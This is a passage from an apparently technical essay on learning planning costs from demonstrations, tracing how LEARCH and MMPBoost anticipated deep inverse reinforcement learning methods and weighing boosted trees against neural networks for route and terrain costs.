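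Google's final driving system combined a network with individual costs, had 360 million parameters and took 1.4 GPU-years to train. It improved exact matches worldwide by about 16 per cent relative to the hand-tuned costs. In use, it works much like LEARCH, computing every segment's cost in advance and finding the route with an ordinary fast graph search.

### How far LEARCH anticipated these methods

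MMPBoost combined a nonlinear cost function with the difference in counts nine years before Wulfmeier and colleagues did. But they start their derivation from Ziebart's linear maximum entropy method, which has its own difference in counts, and add backpropagation. They cite the 2006 paper on linear MMP among methods with hand-selected features, but do not cite MMPBoost or LEARCH. Vlastelica and colleagues trace their method to loss-augmented inference, the technique behind MMP's loss-augmented planning, but do not cite any of Ratliff's papers.

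Finn and colleagues cite LEARCH as an earlier way to learn nonlinear costs, but object that it generally works on designed features instead of raw states. Barnes and colleagues cite it for replacing MMP's quadratic programming with stochastic gradient descent. This understates LEARCH's contribution, which was to take subgradient steps in function space; linear MMP already used subgradient steps. These citations suggest that deep reward learning draws more on the work that led to LEARCH than on LEARCH itself.

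Textbooks and surveys give a similar account. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents Wulfmeier's network as the nonlinear extension of maximum entropy and argues that margin methods bias the learned reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches margin methods alongside maximum entropy and describes them as highly effective when one reward function is clearly better than the alternatives. Both texts present maximum entropy as finding a distribution over reward functions, which is misleading because the method in the equations above learns one cost function and a distribution over paths.

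Deep methods mostly stopped using a growing sum of regressors, because a network can improve without getting larger. *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory* (2017) still uses the idea. It trains the blocks of a residual network, each of which adds a correction to a running total, as a sequence of weak classifiers. Each block takes the output of the blocks before it as input, whereas every regressor in LEARCH takes the original features, so the blocks can build up new features in a way that a sum of trees cannot.

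### Where trees may still have an advantage

None of the later comparisons in this section tests boosted trees against a deep network on the same planning data. The case for trees rests on what they compute and on older experiments.

One advantage of boosted trees over networks is speed on an ordinary processor. With 50 features, a network with two hidden layers of 18 units needs 1,242 multiplications per cell, while 100 ten-leaf trees need about 340 comparisons by the earlier estimate. A graphics processor can make the network faster because it handles many multiplications at once. The choice of units also doesn't affect trees, since a split at a slope of 20 per cent is the same as one at 0.2, whereas a network's kernel changes with the scale of its inputs.

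Trees are most promising when engineers already have good features but few demonstrations, as on Crusher's overhead data, where Ratliff and colleagues preferred a linear cost with a few simple trees. The small gain from hidden layers in Google Maps is consistent with this, but the network was small and was not compared with boosted trees. A convolutional network has a much clearer advantage when the useful features must be extracted from raw images, as in the Warcraft maps.

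Trees could also be trained with the signal that did better in Google Maps. LEARCH's regression works with fractional visitation counts, so expected counts could replace the loss-augmented path without changing the tree-fitting step. Comparing that version with a network on the same features would separate the effect of the hard minimum from that of the trees, which the existing experiments do not do.
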